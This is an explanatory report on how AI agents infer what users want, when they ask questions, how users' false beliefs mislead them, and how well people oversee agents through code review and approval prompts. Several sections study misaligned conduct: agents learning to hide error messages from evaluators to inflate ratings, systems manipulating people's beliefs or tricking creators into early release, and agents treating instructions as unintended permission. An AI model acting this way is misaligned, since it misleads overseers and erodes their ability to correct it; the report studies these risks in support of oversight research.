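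The user's understanding of the system enters through this same term. The machine calculates Q from an action's actual effects, but the user chooses actions based on the effects she expects. If she is wrong, the machine may take her mistake as evidence that she wants something she doesn't.

Milli and Dragan give a simple case in which the term matters. A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must work out whether they may also walk on the grass. Suppose it starts by putting the chance that the grass is forbidden at 50 per cent, and then sees a person take the pavement. She was certain to do this if the grass is forbidden, but equally likely to take either route if the grass is allowed and she is simply going somewhere. The robot should now raise its estimate that the grass is forbidden to two-thirds.

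But suppose the robot sees the same walk and assumes that she is demonstrating the rules for its benefit. It then reasons that if the grass were allowed, she would have walked on it to show that. Since she didn't, the robot concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

A literal reading of a person's action assumes that she acted to get what she wants, without regard to what the machine would learn from it. A pragmatic reading, which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic, assumes that she chose the action to be informative. People often read one another pragmatically. If a colleague says that some of the reports are finished, you conclude that others are not. "Literal" here refers to the assumption about how the person chose her action, not to following the exact words of an instruction, so even a literal machine may infer much more than she said.

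A pragmatic machine can learn more from less, but only if the user really is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption does less harm when it is wrong. They proved that in any game where person and machine share the payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a pragmatic machine with a user who teaches
2. a literal machine with a user who teaches
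3. a literal machine with a user who simply acts
4. a pragmatic machine with a user who simply acts

Each machine responds as well as possible to the kind of user it is designed for, so the pragmatic machine does at least as well as the literal one with a user who teaches, and the literal machine does at least as well as the pragmatic one with a user who simply acts. The proof links these two comparisons by assuming that a literal machine does at least as well with a user who teaches as with one who simply acts.

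Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal, crossing coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. Some were paid only for their own score. Others were told that another person would learn from their route, and that the learner's score would be added to their bonus. Milli and Dragan had both the literal and the pragmatic machine infer from the routes which colours were safe.

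As the theory predicts, treating ordinary behaviour as teaching worked significantly worse than treating teaching as ordinary behaviour. More surprisingly, the literal machine was also more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the pragmatic machine did not show the expected advantage.

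Part of the reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so in the way the model assumes. The pragmatic model described behaviour better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell by ten percentage points but was still no worse than the literal machine's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. Giving the machine a model that predicted people's moves better did not help, and Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse at inferring goals.

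Moves on a grid are very different from requests in English, and these participants thought they were teaching a person, but the same danger exists when a user instructs an AI agent. An agent might infer that its user doesn't want to keep any of the files in her folder because she didn't name any. That would be reasonable if she had worded her request carefully, but she saw no need to.

### When a question is worth asking

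A system can ask its user what she wants instead of inferring it. Suppose a user tells her agent to send a confidential report to Sam, and she has two colleagues of that name. The agent is 70 per cent sure which one she means. Sending the report to the wrong Sam would be ten times as bad as interrupting her with a question. If the interruption counts as a loss of 1, acting on the best guess has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Asking has a loss of 1 if she answers correctly, so the agent should ask. With these losses, it should act without asking only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

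This assumes that she understands the question. Suppose the agent asks whether she means Sam Lee, and she sometimes confuses the two surnames. If she has a 10 per cent chance of answering wrongly, whichever Sam she means, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. At 20 per cent it is 3, the same as for guessing. At 30 per cent her answer is useless, because even an answer that contradicts the agent's guess only makes the two Sams equally likely.

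A misunderstanding about the system can spoil an answer in the same way. If the agent asked the folder user for permission to delete her old drafts, she might agree because she thought she could recover them later. Adding the word "permanently" to the question would take no more of her time and would expose the mistake.

A question also has no value if the answer would not change what the machine does. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) quantify this for planning tasks, where a program can calculate the best plan. They measure the value of a missing fact by how far, while the fact is unknown, the safest plan could fall short of the best one. If the same plan is best either way, the value is zero. In one task, an agent plans a blend of sweets from records with out-of-date prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250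 to $2,800 but does not change the best blend, so the agent does not need to ask about it. It does need to ask about the price of maltose, because correcting that price changes the best blend.

Even a clear instruction sometimes calls for a question. Critch and Krueger imagine a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it. It is more sensible for her intern to suspect that she does not know about the allergy, and to ask her, than to conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. Asking informs the doctor as much as the intern.

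### How language-model agents take instructions

How today's language-model agents respond to a vague request, including whether they guess or ask, depends largely on their training. They do not normally calculate probabilities over a list of possible goals. Developers train a model first on a vast body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by rewarding the responses that people or automated graders prefer.

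Some incentives favour guessing over asking the user. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that most tests of agents supply complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores as well as one that asks.

Agents also take instructions from more than one source. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that rank these sources. Broadly, the developer's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. This ranking helps when two instructions conflict, but not when all the sources leave something out.

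OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a long task went on, and that training them to remember made them follow the user's wishes for longer. An agent can also misinterpret an instruction it remembers. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something their users had not intended.

### How often agents ask, and how much it helps

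Without prompting, the coding agents of 2024 and 2025 hardly ever asked users clarifying questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real software bug reports, leaving out important details. A second model, which had the full report, played the user. Even when the researchers told the agents that they could ask about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44 per cent of the cases where it should have, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 97 per cent, and Qwen 3 Coder in all of them. When they told the agents that asking was critical to success, Sonnet 4's figure fell to 18 per cent, and it seldom asked needlessly. Qwen 3 Coder still never asked, while Llama 3.1 asked nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing.

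Some evidence suggests that agents ask more often in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that on complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. The finding does not show whether Claude Code asked about the right things, or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

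Choosing the right question seems to be the harder part. Trinh and colleagues gave four models from early 2026 tasks with three to five gaps each, many of which emerged only after work began. When the models had all the information, they completed 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed less than 40 per cent. Its questions covered 61 per cent of the gaps, but nearly half of them were irrelevant. GPT-5.4's questions covered 23 per cent of the gaps. The drop in success would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers built these tasks so that missing a single gap meant failure.

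*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether agents ask about a user's standing rules before they need them. Most agents rarely asked, and they solved only 15 to 24 per cent of the later tasks that depended on such a rule, compared with 83 to 97 per cent when they were told the rule. Forcing them to ask more questions helped little, since no more than about one question in ten uncovered a standing rule.

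Newer models have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues tested four on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. Each task was missing important facts, and most also had decoys, which sounded just as important but did not affect the best plan. For example, a decoy might be a second van's return deadline when only the first van's deadline mattered. Before submitting a plan, three of the models learned 39 to 52 per cent of the important facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the decoys. The fourth asked hardly any questions. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 per cent of the tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had every fact from the start. On a group of larger tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37 per cent of the important facts.

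When agents do ask questions, it can help a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on software jobs for which real clients had paid at least $4,000. They instructed each agent to question a simulated client before writing any code. For two of the models, they compared the results with those of agents that could not ask questions and agents that received the complete requirements.

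| Share of tasks completed | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Some of the rest came from agents' misunderstandings. Across the nine models in the study, agents later answered incorrectly on 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

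Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. It completed more tasks as a result, including kinds it had not trained on. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026), also trained to ask, asked questions in response to 86 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed 84 per cent of the time.

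Nearly all these results depend on simulated users, who are more forthcoming than real ones. Li and colleagues even had another model check each of the client's answers for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. Tang and colleagues compared a simulated user with 19 people, who took part in 79 sessions with the same agent. After a wrong plan, the simulated user left out the fact that would have corrected it in 7 per cent of replies. The people left it out in 43 per cent, even though it was in their notes, and often said only that the plan was wrong. The agent still reached a workable plan in more than nine sessions out of ten because it could revise its plan twice, but revising a plan does not help after an action that can't be undone, such as deleting files.

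## What a system learns from a user who misunderstands it

Critch and Krueger point out that if a user fails at a task because of a false belief, a system that makes no allowance for such beliefs will infer that she wanted to fail. People usually judge one another more carefully. When a law student fails an exam, we suspect a lack of ability if the student has a poor memory and a lack of effort if the student has an excellent one.

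A false belief about the system is harder to spot, because the user's command may look sensible. A user who wants her old files gone forever might say "Delete the old files," but so might one who wrongly thinks she can get them back.

### One command, two explanations

Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's users want their old files permanently deleted, and they give the delete command with probability 0.9. The other 90 per cent only want a tidy folder. Among them, users who know that deletion is permanent give the command with probability 0.05, and users who think they can recover the files give it with probability 0.8.

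If the agent assumes that every user knows deletion is permanent, Bayes' rule gives:

P(wants permanent deletion | command) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

Now suppose the agent allows that 70 per cent of the users who only want tidiness are mistaken. The chance that one of them gives the command is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.575, and the result changes:

P(wants permanent deletion | command) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.575) = 0.09 / 0.6075 ≈ 15%

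At 67 per cent, it looks likely that the user wants the files permanently deleted. At 15 per cent, the agent should move them to the trash, which suits most users and adds one step for the rest. Even if only 10 per cent of the users who want tidiness were mistaken, the probability would fall from 67 to 44 per cent.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't correct the agent's error. Suppose the user gives the same command for a second folder, and her two choices are independent given what she wants and believes. The agent that assumes every user understands the command becomes 97 per cent sure that she wants permanent deletion. The agent that allows for mistakes moves only from 15 to 17 per cent, because a mistaken user would repeat the command too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a related proof that when a person demonstrates a task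 while slightly mistaken about its objective, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

The agent also can't work out the share of mistaken users by counting commands. In the example, about 61 per cent of all users would give the command. The same percentage would give it if nobody were mistaken and 66 per cent wanted permanent deletion, even though those two groups of users want very different things.

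As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the theory, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both her goals and how she acts on them. Designers therefore have to assume how people choose, as Milli and Dragan did, or learn it from other data. Skalse and Abate later showed that a wrong assumption almost always leads the system to infer the wrong goals. Since no model of human behaviour is free of error, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model makes the inferred goals slightly wrong or badly wrong.

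### Learning the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals

One solution is to watch the user on tasks where the goal is already known. If she is supposed to land a spacecraft between two flags and is trying to do so, but steers it into the ground, her goal can't explain the crash. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a method on this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They treat a user's actions as nearly the best ones according to her internal dynamics model, meaning her beliefs about what each command or action will cause.

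Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that she expects to reach state s′ after taking action a in state s. Reddy and colleagues then define the value she sees in each action with a formula called the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ follows her own T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′ open to her

R and γ are the reward and the weight on later rewards, as in the assistance game, and V is the value she sees in being in state s. The equation is "soft" because V takes every available action into account, with most of the weight on the best ones. The probability that she takes action a follows nearly the same rule that Milli and Dragan used, except that Q now depends on the effects she expects instead of the real ones:

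π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

To find T, the method collects her actions on several tasks whose rewards are known. It searches for the one set of beliefs, shared by all the tasks, that makes those actions most likely. In symbols, it minimises

−Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where i runs over the tasks and the inner sum over the actions she took in each, while requiring every Qᵢ to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. In practice Reddy and colleagues relax that requirement and add a penalty for violating it, which makes the search manageable.

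Once the machine has an estimate of T, it can help the user with tasks whose goals it doesn't know. When she presses a button, the machine uses T to predict the result she expects, then takes the action that will actually come closest to producing it. A machine that had learned the folder user's beliefs would respond to her "delete" by moving files to the trash.

### Why one task is not enough

A system that learns from only one task cannot tell which of many possible beliefs explains the user's behaviour. Suppose a player on a grid keeps pressing the left button to reach a target in the top row. She may believe that "left" moves her up one square, or that it takes her straight to the target from anywhere. As Reddy and colleagues note, an algorithm trained on only one task can explain almost anything she does by assuming she always expects the best possible outcome.

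Their main remedy is to use several tasks with different goals. If the player also presses "left" to reach a target halfway up the grid, the belief that "left" jumps to the top row no longer explains her choice, because the jump would carry her past the target. The belief that "left" means "up" explains her choice in both tasks.

They also tried assuming that the user's beliefs resemble reality. In this version, each button she presses stands for some real action that she meant to take:

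T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a), summed over all real actions b

T_real describes what actions really do, and f is the probability that the user meant b when she pressed a. This approach works for the folder user because by "delete" she means the real operation "move to the trash". It would not work for a user who believes an agent can restore permanently deleted files, because no real action does that.

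Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the target. They scrambled the users' four direction buttons, either the same way everywhere or differently from square to square. The estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. Assuming that each button stood for a real action helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when it varied.

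Another simulated user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia. She thought the arrow keys set its speed, when they actually changed its speed, so she kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs. With its help, she tended to steer the point straight to the target.

A third simulation tested whether the method could help a system learn a user's goals. A standard algorithm that assumed the user understood her buttons failed to learn her goals from her scrambled play. When it instead used Reddy and colleagues' estimate of her beliefs about the buttons, it learned her goals accurately. A rival method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

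### The Lunar Lander study

Simulated users hold exactly the false beliefs that a researcher gives them. To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could stand in nine places, which gave the method nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

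The players' actions suited a slower game better than the one they were playing. They seemed to underestimate gravity, and often crashed. The assistance predicted what each command would have done in the slower game and fired the thrusters to produce that result in the real one.

With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. If the help had no effect, differences as large as these would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such studies. The lander moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, because they could now switch quickly between thrusters to steady it. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

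| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |

Only the first difference could easily be due to chance. Without help, players mostly felt that the game responded to their button presses but didn't do what they intended. The third row is less reassuring, because players felt that they understood the physics better even though nobody had corrected them. They felt this way because the game now behaved more as they had imagined. A player who relied on this help for a year might be no better prepared to land without it.

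The study is good evidence that this kind of help works, but weaker evidence about why. It compared the help only with no help, and another way of slowing or steadying the lander might have worked as well. Nobody can check the estimated beliefs directly, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through. For each participant, the help used a model fitted to the play of earlier participants, so it did not depend on learning each player's own beliefs. This worked because the participants shared the same misconception. The researchers got the same result when they later fitted a model to each person's own play.

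The method would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. The models of belief in the continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and the method assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed while it learns them. A user of a coding agent has beliefs about hundreds of commands and revises those beliefs whenever the agent surprises her. The method would also need many examples of her actions on tasks where her goal was already clear.

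### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

People's mistaken beliefs can also shape a system during training, when developers reward it for behaviour that human evaluators prefer. In an early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera, so the training rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp it.

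Modern agents offer many more chances for this, because much of their work happens out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software for someone who sees only a log. The agent has already installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point to the evaluator, and may now try to install a package called CUDA, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Success adds 10 points. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message.

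An open attempt is worth 11 points if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, an average of 3.5. An attempt that hides errors is worth 11 or −5, an average of 3, so the agent should work openly.

When the evaluator's log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure, worth −5 in total, or stopped after the drivers, worth 1. If she thinks the two equally likely, she values that log at −2. The plan that hides errors then seems to be worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, and training on her ratings favours it.

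| Plan | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

She suspects a hidden failure half the time, so she isn't naive. With these numbers, though, the open plan wins only if she does so more than five times in six.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better by leading the evaluator to overestimate its work. A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of working, so the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure will value that log at −4.4. An open attempt has a true average of −2.5 but looks better to her, so training teaches the agent to make the attempt, even though stopping would be better, to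 prove that it is hiding nothing.

They proved that when what the evaluator sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, a plan that looks best but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The agent can arrive at such a plan without intending to deceive, just by becoming good at earning approval.

### When the true goal can be recovered

If the developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could attach her approval to what she thought had happened instead of what really happened. In the case of the robot hand, they would learn that she likes seeing the ball grasped. Lang and colleagues worked out when this succeeds, assuming unlimited ratings and exact knowledge of her beliefs. The ratings reveal the true goal, apart from a constant that makes no difference to behaviour, exactly when

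ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

B lists the probabilities the user assigns to each sequence of events after each observation she might make, and Γ converts the values of individual states into the values of whole sequences. The condition means that any change to her goal that alters the value of some sequence also alters the value she expects after at least one observation.

The CUDA example fails this test. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks both settings are equally likely, adding 10 points to the value of success with hiding on and taking 10 from the value of success with hiding off leaves every rating unchanged. The ratings are therefore consistent with a goal that strongly favours hiding. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs still learned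 to hide errors. In three other cases that misled an ordinary learner, the learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the best plan, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs by a few features she cares about, because a real evaluator does not hold a probability for every possible course of events on a computer. For example, she judges code by whether it is valid and simple and whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. Her rating adds up the features she thinks are present, each multiplied by how much she values it. They proved that her ratings are enough to recover her values if the true features of every possible piece of work are weighted sums of the features she believes she saw in the examples.

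Suppose a user rates four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability among them. Her ratings don't depend on what she thinks of vulnerabilities, so they would be the same even if she liked vulnerabilities. If she then rates a fifth piece and notices its vulnerability, a learner that accounts for her mistaken belief that the earlier piece was safe can recover her values. An ordinary learner would treat her approval of the earlier piece as approval of unsafe code.

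Both results depend on knowing what the evaluator believes, which is hard to determine. Lang and colleagues show that if the condition above holds, a sufficiently small error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one, provided it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that the practical gain from modelling hidden beliefs depends on how accurately one can estimate them.

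It may be easier to look at more of an agent's work. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to search an agent's full record for deception and penalised the agent for any that model found. This reduced deception in small language models.

### Language models and mistaken requests

Today's language models can often guess what a user believes from an ordinary conversation, without fitting an internal dynamics model, but they don't always use the guess. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error about a missing module and asks an agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An agent that does exactly as she asks will reinstall the package without fixing the error.

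Ruan and colleagues tested six models on 390 requests that rested on a mistake of this kind, in programming, education, culture and personal preferences. They compared a plain request for help with one that told the model to first work out the user's beliefs and background, then use them in its solution. For some models they also tried a general instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the average score for solution quality.

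| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 24 | 20 |
| Reason step by step | 26 | 21 |
| Infer the user's beliefs first | 37 | 31 |
| Same, after ten turns of conversation | 68 | 62 |

Telling the models to think about the user helped much more than just telling them to think. Seeing the conversation helped even more, though part of that gain probably came from clues about the problem. Correct information about the user's beliefs generally improved the solutions, while information taken from a different user made them worse on average. This suggests that the content of the beliefs mattered, not just the reminder to be careful.

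Training also helped. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, both for identifying the user's beliefs and background and for solving the problem. In ten-turn conversations, its solution scores had been between 25 and 47 before training, and they rose by 8 to 11 points.

These scores warrant some caution because a language model wrote the mistaken beliefs and the conversations, and another graded the answers. The grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models under test, although it agreed with human experts on 83 per cent of a sample of solutions. But the weakness also appears in real coding sessions, where the same researchers judged that agents noticed and adapted to a flawed instruction only 19 per cent of the time.

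### The dual-use objection

A machine that can infer a user's false beliefs can also exploit them. Critch and Krueger call research on belief inference "dual use" for this reason. They argue that a system with a detailed enough model of a person could work out what she would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief. Even a system able to fool only a few people might trick its creators into releasing it too soon. They also worry that a system that learns preferences could satisfy someone's short-term wishes to win her trust and later abuse it.

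Researchers already test language models for part of this skill. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can move people and objects between rooms so that someone ends up with a particular belief. In one example, the model must get Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception.

One reply is that ignorance of the user's beliefs does not make a system safe. The agent in the CUDA example had no model of the evaluator's mind, but it still learned to exploit her uncertainty by hiding errors, because that earned better ratings. A model of her beliefs at least lets developers separate what she approves of from what she would approve of if she knew the facts. A system that pursues the second has less reason to mislead her. But this reply assumes that the developers have recovered her true goal, which they could not do in the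 CUDA example. It also does not address a fraudster or an advertiser who wants to mislead her.

Critch and Krueger suggest partial solutions. They want developers to use what a system learns about people's preferences only within methods that also make it act on those preferences. They also see a case for reserving detailed models of human thinking for independent safety testers, partly so that companies can't tune their systems to pass the tests.

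A system that detects a user's false belief can work around it or tell the user about it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until it gets in the person's way. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator and hands it to him. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) instead notifies a person about objects relevant to her task when she is wrong about them. Fetching the apple is quicker, and in a game like Lunar Lander there is no time to explain. But a user who is told "these files will not go to the trash" can check the claim, and will know it the next time she gives the command.

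## How well people check the work of AI agents

An agent that understands its user well will still make mistakes, and often only the user can catch them. To do so, she has to notice that something needs checking, find evidence that would expose an error, and interpret that evidence correctly.

Suppose an agent writes a program to work out what each member of a club owes. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it also ignores refunds. A test with only a cancelled charge would give the right total, so the user needs to test a refund to expose the error. A member with an approved $50 charge and a $50 refund should owe nothing, but the program gives $50. The user must then recognise that $50 is wrong, which is easy to miss if she only checks whether the program runs. She could also find the error by reading the code, if she can follow it.

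### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted this error and others like it in the work of a coding agent. They had 36 people who knew some Python each complete six short tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the participant's file, and automatic tests then ran on it. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, an error that no visible warning or failed test reveals.

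Before handing in the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that every requirement was met.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. But of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result, they resolved only 28, or 39 per cent. The other 43 cases went wrong at different points:

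| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible error, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

Nearly all of these people checked the work, but most chose checks that could not have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for, which produces a reassuring reply but no independent judgement.

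In 34 of the 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence also did not follow the difficulty of the task. Nine of 12 participants caught the billing error, and average confidence on that task was 4.5. Only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling program merged classes that ran back to back, and average confidence there was 4.1.

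Programming skill helped people resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of theirs, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A likely reason is that people usually get no feedback about the errors they miss.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that people would catch more errors if they slowed down, though they might. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking. Data from eye-tracking glasses and from a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict whether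 participants would succeed.

### Three meanings of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she has checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see her do, such as reading code, running tests or asking questions. Effective oversight is whether she found and fixed the error.

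Behavioural oversight was common in the experiment, with participants going beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. Effective oversight was much rarer. Of the measures of perceived oversight that Dissanayake and colleagues collected, confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight, and people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they resolved. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding an error probably makes people feel thorough.

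A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits what people said in earlier interviews, where one person said an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The effect is worth testing again before anyone relies on it, because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

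The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Some of this improvement may have come from practice and some from suspicion. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made him think the questions contained a trap.

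The 39 per cent figure is not an estimate of the share of errors that people catch at work, because the researchers chose the defects and a different choice would have given a different number. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant put in little effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. Professionals have more at stake, and their colleagues may catch what they miss. But they also have to check much longer pieces of work, where an error could be anywhere.

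### Approval prompts

A user can also check an agent's actions one at a time, before they happen, through approval prompts, which are requests for the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. The agent waits for the user to refuse, allow the action once, or tell it not to ask again about actions of that kind. A prompt would have given the user whose agent cleaned up her folder a last chance to save the contract.

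Approval prompts become a weaker safeguard when people see many of them and stop reading, a tendency called approval fatigue. The companies that make coding agents acknowledge the problem. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the maker of the code editor Cursor, say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Even an attentive user may read a command, feel unsure about it and approve it anyway because she assumes the agent knows better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and an approval prompt always shows the agent's decision first.

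Even a rested and sceptical user may have little information with which to judge a request. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products tend to reserve fuller previews for file changes and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py", which runs a script. The request looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

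The same paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. Some reports fell into both groups. According to the paper, the two are linked because people who face hundreds of prompts they cannot interpret have good reason to turn them off.

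### A planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the clearest test of approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

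Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated filter that Anthropic was preparing to use instead of most prompts blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

This is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when nothing warns them to be careful. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so at work, because the testers used a test environment with none of their own files in it and had little to lose. The drop over the session fits approval fatigue, but it may also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. And Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own filter.

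Even in short sessions, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, which is harder to explain by fatigue. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or the study. Anthropic's result does not distinguish between these explanations, and each would need a different fix.

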